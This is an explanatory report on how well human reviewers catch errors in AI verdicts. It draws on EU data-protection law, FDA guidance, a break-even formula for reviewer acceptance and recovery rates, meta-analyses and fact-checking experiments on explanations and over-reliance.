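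The Court held that calculating the score could itself be a decision. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Where a score plays such a "determining role", the GDPR prohibits the agency from producing it automatically unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court feared that a narrower reading would leave the applicant without an explanation, because the agency would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank generally would not know how the score had been calculated.

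After SCHUFA, a nominal right to override is therefore a weak defence. The score counted as a decision even though the banks formally had the final say. Suppose an outside agency uses AI to check statements on loan applications, and labels one applicant's statement about her job "contradicted". If lenders refuse almost everyone with that label, the same reasoning could make the label a decision. However, the Court emphasised that three parties were involved, so the judgment does not settle what happens when the AI and the reviewer belong to the same organisation.

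"In almost all cases" describes how much influence a score has, not how often people make mistakes by following it. Suppose an AI is right about 97 applicants out of 100. A perfect reviewer would follow it 97 times, and a reviewer who accepted every verdict would follow it 100 times. Those totals barely distinguish the two. It would be more useful to know whether each reviewer opened the documents and what they did with the three wrong verdicts.

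The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a separate package on data protection. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a later draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to drop the change. The European Parliament had not taken a position when EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reviewed the package. The existing rules remain in force until the institutions agree.

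### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors make decisions. A statute exempts software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support or provide recommendations to health professionals, and must let them "independently review the basis" of those recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

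Criterion 4, which requires independent review, comes closest to having an AI explain and a person decide. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and on what data. The output should also show how the recommendation relates to the patient and what information is missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool ranks cancer drugs by the results of published studies. The doctor can see the full reports as well as the software's short summary of each study's strength and which studies most closely match her patient.

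Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency connects this with automation bias, which it believes increases under time pressure and can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert appeared. Its only cited source for this is a 2004 conference paper. The exemption is also limited to software for expert users, so software that advises patients or their caregivers counts as a device however well it explains its advice.

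The FDA has become more willing to let software give a single answer. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA took a specific output, such as one course of treatment, as a sign that the software was replacing the clinician's judgement (C&M Health Law, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2022). It still holds that such an output fails one of the criteria, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the FDA also added language under Criterion 4 about urgency and the level of automation. A single recommendation is closer to a verdict than a list of options is, so the clinician's ability to check it now matters more.

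Criterion 4 requires more than letting doctors ignore the software, which they can do anyway. But it depends on what the developer intends and provides, so the tool does not become a medical device if a doctor never opens a study.

### What the texts assume about reviewers

These rules share the empirical assumption that a person who can inspect the reasons for an output can catch its errors. The AI Act pairs the ability to interpret an output with the power to reverse it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions and often lets them contest the result. The FDA expects clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation to rely on their own judgement.

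The assumption may be right, but the texts are not evidence for it, because they show what the law requires rather than what reviewers do. None of them sets a minimum recovery rate or calls for measuring one. The FDA comes closest, noting that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets Criterion 4. But passing such a test might show only that clinicians can follow the explanation. Trials with clinicians are needed to find out whether they reject wrong advice.

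A model's rationale can hide an error, as the one about the Millbrook pool did. The FDA's cancer example guards against this by including the studies themselves. Article 14 is vaguer because it mentions "interpretation tools and methods", and a supplier might argue that a fluent rationale is one of them.

### False security and misplaced blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, create a false sense of security, and make it easier for vendors and policymakers to escape responsibility. For example, an agency that would never let an unreliable algorithm decide benefit claims by itself may adopt it because a caseworker will approve each result, even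 if she catches none of the errors.

Working conditions are part of the problem. Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

How well people can oversee an AI probably depends on the task. An editor who can open an inspector's report is better able to check the AI's answer than an official judging a prediction about someone's future behaviour, because no record yet shows whether the prediction is right. But Green's worry about legitimacy applies to claim verification too. A newspaper might buy an inaccurate tool because an editor will sign off on every verdict. If Green is right, the newspaper should find out before buying the tool whether editors catch its mistakes.

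While Green focuses on the institutions that adopt such systems, Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) focuses on the person who gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility and so protect the technology, even if the operator had little control over it. John Naughton, in a newspaper column reproduced on his blog Memex, applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver of an Uber car.

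An editor with 90 seconds per claim and no access to the documents would be in a similar position. If a false verdict were printed, the record would show that she approved it, but not that she had no real chance to check it. She would deserve more of the blame if she had the documents and enough time. Elish's argument is therefore strongest against rules that make a person responsible without giving them control.

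### The case for human authority

Accountability is nevertheless a good reason to give a person the final decision. Someone harmed by a false verdict can ask an editor to explain it, and the newspaper can discipline her if she was careless. Nobody can hold a model accountable in that way. But Elish's objection limits this argument, because naming a person achieves little if she could not have prevented the error. The newspaper can also take responsibility for its verdicts without having an editor approve each one.

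Another reason is contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it. If a person had been able to see the evidence and change the result, OQ would have had someone to argue with. That person need not have been involved in the original decision, and might judge an appeal more fairly if she had not been.

People may also have information that the system lacks. The FDA expects a health care professional (HCP) to combine a recommendation with "other information and factors of which the HCP is aware". The editor in the pool example might have heard about the leaking roof from a neighbour, or she could phone the council. She could then correct a verdict even if she found no flaw in the model's reasons. Such information is a reason to expect more accurate verdicts, whereas accountability and contestability would be worth having even if accuracy stayed the same. But a reviewer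 who sees hundreds of unfamiliar claims a day may have no relevant knowledge to add.

### Four places to put the final authority

Not all of these reasons require a person to approve every verdict. A person can instead review only the verdicts the system flags as doubtful, hear appeals, or set the rules in advance.

| Placement of authority | Example from the law | Example from a newsroom | Wrong verdicts that escape review |
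|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each verdict | Two people confirm each biometric identification (AI Act) | An editor signs off on every claim | None, if she really checks |
| Reviewing flagged verdicts | Article 14 may allow this where the risk is low enough | An editor sees only claims on which the AI is unsure | Those the system does not flag |
| Hearing appeals | A person can demand human intervention and contest a decision (GDPR) | An editor looks again when someone complains | Those nobody contests |
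| Setting the rules in advance | Suppliers build in oversight measures before sale (AI Act) | An editor decides which kinds of claim the AI may judge | Those the rules allow through |

A person who approves each verdict has the most opportunities to correct the AI but also spends the most time. Several people can share the job, as on Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, where many contributors rate a note before it appears.

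Reviewing only flagged verdicts saves time but limits the recovery rate. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. It flags 200 verdicts as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. If an editor corrected all 60, the whole system's recovery rate would be 60%, and if the editor corrected only half of them, it would be 30%. The other 40 errors would be published without an editor seeing them, so flagging works worst when the AI is confident in its wrong verdicts.

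An applicant whom an AI wrongly labels dishonest will probably appeal, but one whose false statement the AI accepts has no reason to. The person who hears appeals therefore sees a biased sample of the AI's errors, though she may also receive new evidence from the applicant.

Setting rules in advance affects every verdict but does not let the person correct an individual one. An editor might forbid the AI to judge claims about crimes by named people, or require at least two documents for every verdict. The two-document rule would not have prevented the error about the Millbrook pool, because the system had found two documents.

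## When review can help: theory and pooled results

An editor who reviews an AI's verdicts can correct its errors, but she can also overturn verdicts that were right. Her review improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she adds, and this gets harder as the AI gets better.

### The break-even condition

Take claims that are simply true or false, so that an editor who rejects a wrong verdict necessarily arrives at the right one. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the editor's acceptance rate and *r* her recovery rate. The AI judges a share *p* of the claims correctly, and she keeps a share *a* of those verdicts. It misjudges the other 1 − *p*, and she corrects a share *r* of them. Adding the two groups gives the accuracy of the pair:

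accuracy of the pair = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The AI alone scores *p*, so the pair beats it only if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* > *p*. Subtracting *pa* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*), with her corrections on the left and the right verdicts she spoils on the right. Dividing by 1 − *p* gives the break-even condition:

*r* > *p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the AI is right about 80 of 100 claims, and the editor keeps 90% of its right verdicts and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. She changes eight right verdicts to wrong ones and corrects six errors, so the pair gets 78 right, two fewer than the AI alone. To match the AI, she would have to correct eight of its 20 errors, a recovery rate of 0.40.

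Now the newspaper buys a model that is right about 95 claims in 100, and the editor still keeps 90% of its correct verdicts. She wrongly overturns nine or ten of them, but the model makes only five errors for her to correct. Even if she catches all five, the pair's accuracy is 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905, below the model's 0.95.

The condition is easier to remember as *r* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*). The left side is how many times more likely the editor is to overturn a wrong verdict than a correct one, and the right side is the odds that the AI is correct.

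| AI accuracy (*p*) | Odds that the AI is right | Break-even *r* if *a* = 0.90 | Break-even *r* if *a* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | Impossible | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

As models improve, a reviewer's false alarms come to matter more than the errors she misses. With a model that is 95% accurate, raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point adds as much accuracy as raising the recovery rate by 19. An editor might therefore overturn a verdict only when she can point to a passage that contradicts it. She could still have corrected the verdict on the Millbrook pool under this rule, because the council's notice named the roof.

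The two rates probably won't stay fixed as the model improves. An editor who rarely sees an error may check less, which raises *a* and lowers *r*, and a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. In the limiting case where an editor ignores the AI and is right about 70% of claims whatever it proposed, *a* and *r* are both 0.70, and the formula gives 0.70 for every value of *p*.

### What the formula leaves out

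The formula gives all errors equal weight. Suppose instead that printing a false claim does a newspaper ten times as much harm as holding back a true one, and that the AI labels 1,000 claims "supported", 50 of which are false. Without review, the 50 errors do 500 units of harm. An editor with an acceptance rate of 0.90 and a recovery rate of 0.60 holds back 95 true claims and lets 20 false ones through, which reduces the harm to 95 + 200 = 295 units. Her review is well worth having even though it lowers accuracy from 95% to 88.5%. If correcting an error is worth *K* times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the break-even recovery rate falls by a factor of *K*. Here *K* is 10, so the rate falls from 1.90, which is impossible because a recovery rate can't exceed 1, to 0.19.

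When there are more than two labels, a person who notices an error must still choose the right label to correct it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an extreme example in which two people sort images into 1,000 classes. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both people see exactly when it is right. Avery would get 80% right alone and Blake 50%. Both keep every right answer and replace every wrong one with their own, so Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake 55%. They are equally good at spotting errors, but Avery's recovery rate, the share of AI errors corrected, is 0.80 and Blake's is 0.50. Claim checkers usually have three labels, so the effect is smaller. An editor who notices 60% of the errors and then picks the right label three times in four has a recovery rate of 0.45.

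Both rates also judge a decision by its outcome, which Fok and Weld object to. If a person is 60% accurate, the AI is 99.999% accurate and the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would instead judge whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what the person could know at the time. By that standard, a low recovery rate does not prove that an editor was careless. But a newspaper that wants to know how many false claims it prints still has to count outcomes.

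The formula does not include accountability, which may be reason enough for a newspaper to keep an editor whose review lowers accuracy by two points. The newspaper can use the formula to calculate that loss, but not to decide whether accountability justifies it.

### Making the answer easier to verify

A good rationale should raise *r* without lowering *a*. Three theories offer different conditions under which it would.

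According to Fok and Weld, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI is asked whether there is a path through a maze. If it only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can quickly check whether the line crosses a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes where the AI's path is wrong, so the two together can do better than either alone, even when the AI is worse at mazes than she is.

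An AI's written reasons often do not prove its answer. Fok and Weld contrast two tasks in which the AI highlights part of a text. When the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the source is trustworthy, a highlighted sentence that names Ulm as his birthplace proves the answer. When the question is whether a film review is favourable, highlighted praise for the special effects is not enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

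On this theory, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters little for a single decision. Even a perfectly faithful list of the model's weights is useless if nobody can check it.

Fok and Weld support their case with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification and the pair outperformed both. Three of those five involved trivia or other questions with several possible answers. In the remaining three results, the pair outperformed both without verifiable explanations, but it had also done so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already public. An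 independent classification by people who had not seen the results would be more convincing.

Verification can also expose a flawed explanation without showing whether the answer is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is bad, but another may exist. If a rationale misquotes the inspector's report, the verdict may still be correct, and an editor who rejects the verdict because of the misquotation lowers her acceptance rate. A verdict of "not enough evidence" is even harder to verify. One passage can prove that a claim is true, but the editor would have to repeat the search to confirm that no such passage exists.

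### Making checking worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. They accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. On this view, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much work as doing the task.

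The theory was tested with mazes. Participants had to find the one true exit among four, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and that route ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the AI's route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, grids of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The second experiment tested written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace for themselves, and over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted route. A third, exploratory experiment turned the highlighted route blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted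 none of the AI's wrong answers. In a test of payment with 114 people, over-reliance was lower when a correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results suggest that over-reliance is not a fixed human weakness. But a wall in a maze is a flaw people can see in the explanation, and the rationale about the swimming pool had no such flaw. The editor found the error by opening two documents, so to provide the same benefit, a claim-checking tool must make the documents easy to consult, for example by linking each statement to its source sentence. The experiments also focused on how often people accepted the AI's wrong exits, which is not the same as a recovery rate.

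### Removing the recommendation

Tim Miller thinks the verdict is part of the problem. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he compares two imaginary friends, Bluster, who always says what you should do and then justifies it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most AI tools resemble Bluster, and Miller argues that their users fixate on the recommended answer and get little help in exploring the others. His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, offers evidence for and against each hypothesis and generally makes no recommendation.

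His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). She can then look at the other two diagnoses in the same way.

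A similar page for the pool claim would have had one column of evidence for the claim and one against. Even if the model had misread the chlorine remark and listed it as support, the leaking roof should have appeared in the column against. But this format depends on the model sorting the evidence correctly. Liang and Sonntag's system listed a finding of 76–85% as support for a claim of 10–20%, and a two-column page would have shown that finding in the wrong column.

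Miller draws on research about expert decisions. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best formed an early hypothesis and looked for evidence against it. This supports letting the editor form a view and test it, which is harder when a tool opens with "supported". In related experiments, people judge first and then see the AI's answer. Miller still regards this approach as Bluster, because the AI argues only for its own answer.

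Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore, so it suits a contested story better than a queue of 300 viral posts. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations may also ignore evidence, and that the approach will probably demand more mental effort. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of it. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than they did with recommendations, but under-reliance rose slightly. If the AI is very accurate, even a slight rise in under-reliance could cancel the gain in accuracy.

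### Where the theories part

The three theories suggest much the same first step for a newspaper, which is to show editors the council's own words instead of a smooth paragraph about them. They differ on what else would help. If the newspaper paid editors for accuracy or gave them more time, Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect them to catch more errors. Fok and Weld would expect this only if the screen showed something that could settle the claim. Miller would worry that editors spent the extra time looking for reasons to agree with the model.

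The theories also differ on easy claims. The cost-benefit theory predicts that a rationale, however verifiable, adds little when the editor could settle the claim unaided in ten seconds.

If the newspaper hid the verdict and editors then made fewer mistakes, the result would fit both Miller's diagnosis and that of Vasconcelos and colleagues. The editors might have escaped fixation, or they might have improved because they could no longer take the easy option of copying the answer. A better test would keep the verdict and add a quotation that an editor can check in seconds. If editors still accepted wrong verdicts about as often, that would support Miller's diagnosis over the other two.

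### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, and can compare groups of experiments to see what goes with larger or smaller effects. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The meta-analysis reports effects in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is ten points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of about five points.

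People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in claim verification.

Results differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, the pair trailed the better member by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, it led by 0.19, though that lead is based on 34 results and could be due to chance. Claim verification belongs to the less promising group, because choosing between "supported" and "contradicted" is a decision task.

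Relative skill mattered even more. The pair beat its better member by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Stronger people may have a better sense of when to trust the AI, which may explain part of this, but the break-even condition can produce the same pattern without that difference. Suppose an editor is right 70% of the time alone and has an acceptance rate of 0.90 and a recovery rate of 0.50 with any AI. With an AI that is 60% accurate, the pair scores 0.54 + 0.20 = 74% and beats both members. With an AI that is 90% accurate, the pair scores 0.81 + 0.05 = 86%, which is a larger gain over the editor alone but less than the AI scores alone. The meta-analysis also found that people gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger of the two.

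Neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence had a significant effect on either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. Fok and Weld's theory allows a different reading. If only a few explanations let people verify answers, the average effect of all explanations would be close to zero even if those few worked well. The average can't rule this out, because results varied greatly across the experiments in the meta-analysis and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined account for only part of the variation.

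### Other pooled results

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no support, but the explanations added only a small gain over the advice alone. Experiments with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. An earlier, more preliminary meta-analysis also found that explained advice helped, but found no effect from adding explanations to AI predictions.

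The type of explanation did not significantly change the results in Haag's analysis. This does not count against Fok and Weld's theory, because explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let the reader verify the answer, as the Einstein and film examples do. To test the theory, a meta-analysis would have to code each experiment by whether readers could verify the answer.

Other reviews count studies without averaging their effects, so a small study counts as much as a large one. Of 13 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved clinicians' performance, six found no effect and two found harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies. But some of those studies compared doctors who had AI with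 explanations to doctors who had no AI, so the improvement may have come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations.

Very few of these figures separate *a* from *r*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed only experiments that objectively measured over-reliance or under-reliance. It excluded those that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Interventions meant to improve people's reliance helped in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no effect in six.

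### From older models to current ones

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covered AI systems that sorted or scored things, not generative ones. The explanations in such experiments were often highlighted words or lists of influential factors. A language model can write a fluent argument for any verdict, which may persuade more and may also lead the reader to better evidence. A null result for highlighted words is weak evidence about either effect. The overall disadvantage also disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

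The gap reappears in *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues that shares almost no experiments with their earlier one. It was 0.35, compared with 0.23 before. They flagged eight of the 54 experiments behind the new figure as outliers, and without those the gap shrinks to 0.20 but remains significant. The broad pattern therefore holds for generative AI too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that people with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

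*AutoAnalysis* reports more favorable results for explanations than were reported in 2024. In experiments where the AI gave an explanation, people improved more over working alone (*p* = 0.002, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance alone). Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar association when the person and AI together are compared with whichever of them does better alone. They also warn that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without, and they did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

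Even a real gain of this kind would not show that people had become better at catching errors. Suppose an AI is 90% accurate, and an editor working without a rationale has an acceptance rate of 0.85 and a recovery rate of 0.40, so the pair scores 80.5%. A persuasive rationale raises her acceptance rate to 0.95 and lowers her recovery rate to 0.30, which brings the pair's score to 88.5%. The score rises by eight points even though she catches fewer of the AI's errors, and it is still below the 90% the AI would score alone.

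*AutoAnalysis* also has an unusual weakness, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples of 30. The second model's decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring, but the samples are small and two models may make the same mistake.

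Its experiments also use older models than those now on sale, because it includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to run and publish. Under the break-even condition, an acceptance rate of 0.90 may have been high enough with the model in an experiment but far too low with its successor. A newspaper that changes its model would therefore have to measure its editors' acceptance and recovery rates again. In a typical experiment of this kind, people also attend one session with no practice, judge about 30 cases and never learn which answers were right. An editor who uses the same tool for a year may discover where it tends to fail, or may stop opening the documents.

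## Experiments on what the user is shown

Pooled results average over many tasks and many kinds of explanation, so they are little help to a newspaper deciding what to show its editors. Several experiments, including a comparison of types of assistance at Google DeepMind, have addressed that choice more directly by giving people different combinations of verdict, rationale, evidence and statements of uncertainty. Their findings conflict. In one experiment, people who read a wrong rationale did worse than people who had no help. In another, adding a rationale made no detectable difference, and in a third it raised the share of errors that people corrected by 20 percentage points.

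### Explanations against search results

The experiment closest to ordinary fact-checking comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims each as true or false. Half the claims were true. All came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool other people, and each took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify. The model was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model far weaker than current ones, so its error rate is mainly of historical interest, but how people responded to its errors is still informative.

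There were five groups of 16. The first saw only the claim. The second also saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each. The third saw the claim with GPT-3.5's explanation, which included its verdict. The fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth saw both the ten paragraphs and the single explanation. GPT-3.5 had the same ten paragraphs as input when it wrote its explanations, which raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 78%.

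| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | When GPT-3.5's verdict was right | When GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Ten paragraphs and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

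(The figures marked "about" are weighted averages of the two columns to their right.)

Overall, people were as accurate with the explanation as with the paragraphs, and took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. Because there were only two labels, the explanation group's accuracy on claims GPT-3.5 got right is its acceptance rate (87%), and its accuracy on claims GPT-3.5 got wrong is its recovery rate (35%). Random guessing would have corrected half of the errors, and people who saw only the claim got 49% of the same claims right. With an AI that is right 78% of the time and an acceptance rate of 87%, the break-even recovery rate is 46%. The explanation group fell short of that, so its overall accuracy of 74% was below the 78% that GPT-3.5 scored alone.

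People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a reason to slow down. When asked how they had decided, they often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, though some of those quotations were wrong. They also often said that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. No group saw only "true" or "false" from the model, so it is unclear whether people would have followed its verdict just as often without the reasons.

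In 41% of the cases in which someone in the explanation group overcame a wrong explanation, they did so because GPT-3.5 had contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 judged false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but its explanation gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. This defence is fragile because a model that writes better leaves fewer contradictions to find. In the group that also had the paragraphs, reading them accounted for 64% of the cases in which people overcame a wrong explanation.

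Si and colleagues conclude that showing both the explanation and the paragraphs adds nothing to the paragraphs alone, but their data don't support a claim that strong. The group shown both was more accurate than the paragraph group when GPT-3.5 was right (87% against 79%, p = 0.07) and less accurate when it was wrong (43% against 54%), and 16 people per group is too few to show whether either difference is real. In their introduction, they also say the combination significantly reduced over-reliance, but the difference from the explanation-only group (43% against 35%) had a p-value of 0.15.

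### Arguments for both sides

Showing users the case for and against a claim comes close to what Miller recommends, since they get arguments without a recommendation. It reduced over-reliance. On claims that GPT-3.5 had misjudged, users' accuracy rose from 35% with a single explanation to 56% with two (p = 0.009). But on claims it had judged correctly, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73% (p = 0.008), because they could no longer take its answer.

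Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Two-sided arguments lower accuracy by 14 points on the share *p* of claims that the AI gets right and raise it by 21 points on the rest. The effects cancel when 14*p* = 21(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.6. If people's behaviour stayed the same, two-sided arguments would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that is right less than 60% of the time. Few newspapers would buy an AI that inaccurate, but a newspaper especially concerned about printing false claims might use two-sided arguments with a better AI and accept lower overall accuracy.

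A false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre shows why people found the choice hard. The claim was that his 2,326 wins ranked him third among managers of all time. Readers saw an argument for the claim, which attributed the third-place ranking to Wikipedia, and an argument against it, which correctly ranked him fifth. Both were fluent, readers had no way to look up his rank, and some believed the argument for the claim. In 42% of cases, people said they decided as they did because one side seemed stronger than the other.

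In another 27% of cases, the two sides converged. When instructed to argue for a false claim about a sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, GPT-3.5 wrote that the claim was true but also stated the fact that refuted it. Such a failure helps the reader by showing that the model could not build a case for that side. A model that argues more skilfully for falsehoods would not give the reader this clue.

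### Evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, got a more hopeful result with 208 crowdworkers. Each person judged eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, they saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, along with its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could open. Some people also saw a rationale for the verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and some saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. The researchers chose the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong, and high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts.

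| Explanation | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Across the three groups, people used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. How often they used the AI did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.164). The groups were sized to detect a medium effect, so a rationale could still raise over-reliance by three or four percentage points, an increase too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

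About 83% of participants who saw no rationale opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. The rationale evidently replaced some of the reading, and this did no measurable harm in this experiment. However, the documents were short, and the researchers had checked and lightly edited the rationales, so skipping a document was less risky than usual. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

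Warren and colleagues point out that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the sources an AI linked to. In their own experiment, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. They suggest that putting the documents inside the page made checking easier, as the cost-benefit theory of over-reliance predicts. The explanations also referred to the documents by number, and people may have taken fact-checking more seriously than ordinary question-answering. The experiment had no version with outside links, so it does not show how much each factor contributed.

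The answer buttons matter too. In a trial run, the researchers noticed that people choosing between "true" and "false" read the documents and ignored the AI. To turn attention back to the AI, the researchers limited each claim to five minutes and changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". People who doubted a verdict could then decline it without giving another. Someone who chose "Do more research" on a wrong verdict had avoided over-reliance, but may not have known the right verdict. The 36% therefore measures over-reliance but has no matching recovery rate, and it isn't directly comparable with the 65% of wrong verdicts that people accepted from GPT-3.5 when they had only its explanation.

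The researchers removed the sources' names to keep people's opinions of particular outlets from affecting the results. Participants disliked this and tried to guess the sources from the format and style. Some treated statistics as a sign of quality, although a number in an anonymous document proves little. An editor who knows that a notice comes from the council has information these participants lacked.

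### Explaining why the model is unsure

A user can learn from a percentage that a model is unsure, but not what to check. The uncertainty explanations in that experiment came from CLUE, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. CLUE traces the uncertainty to passages that agree or conflict.

CLUE begins by measuring uncertainty as entropy. If the model gives each possible label *y* a probability P(*y*), then

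uncertainty = −Σ P(*y*) log P(*y*)

where the sum runs over the labels. Suppose the model gives the three labels for the Millbrook claim probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.39. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 it is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely labels.

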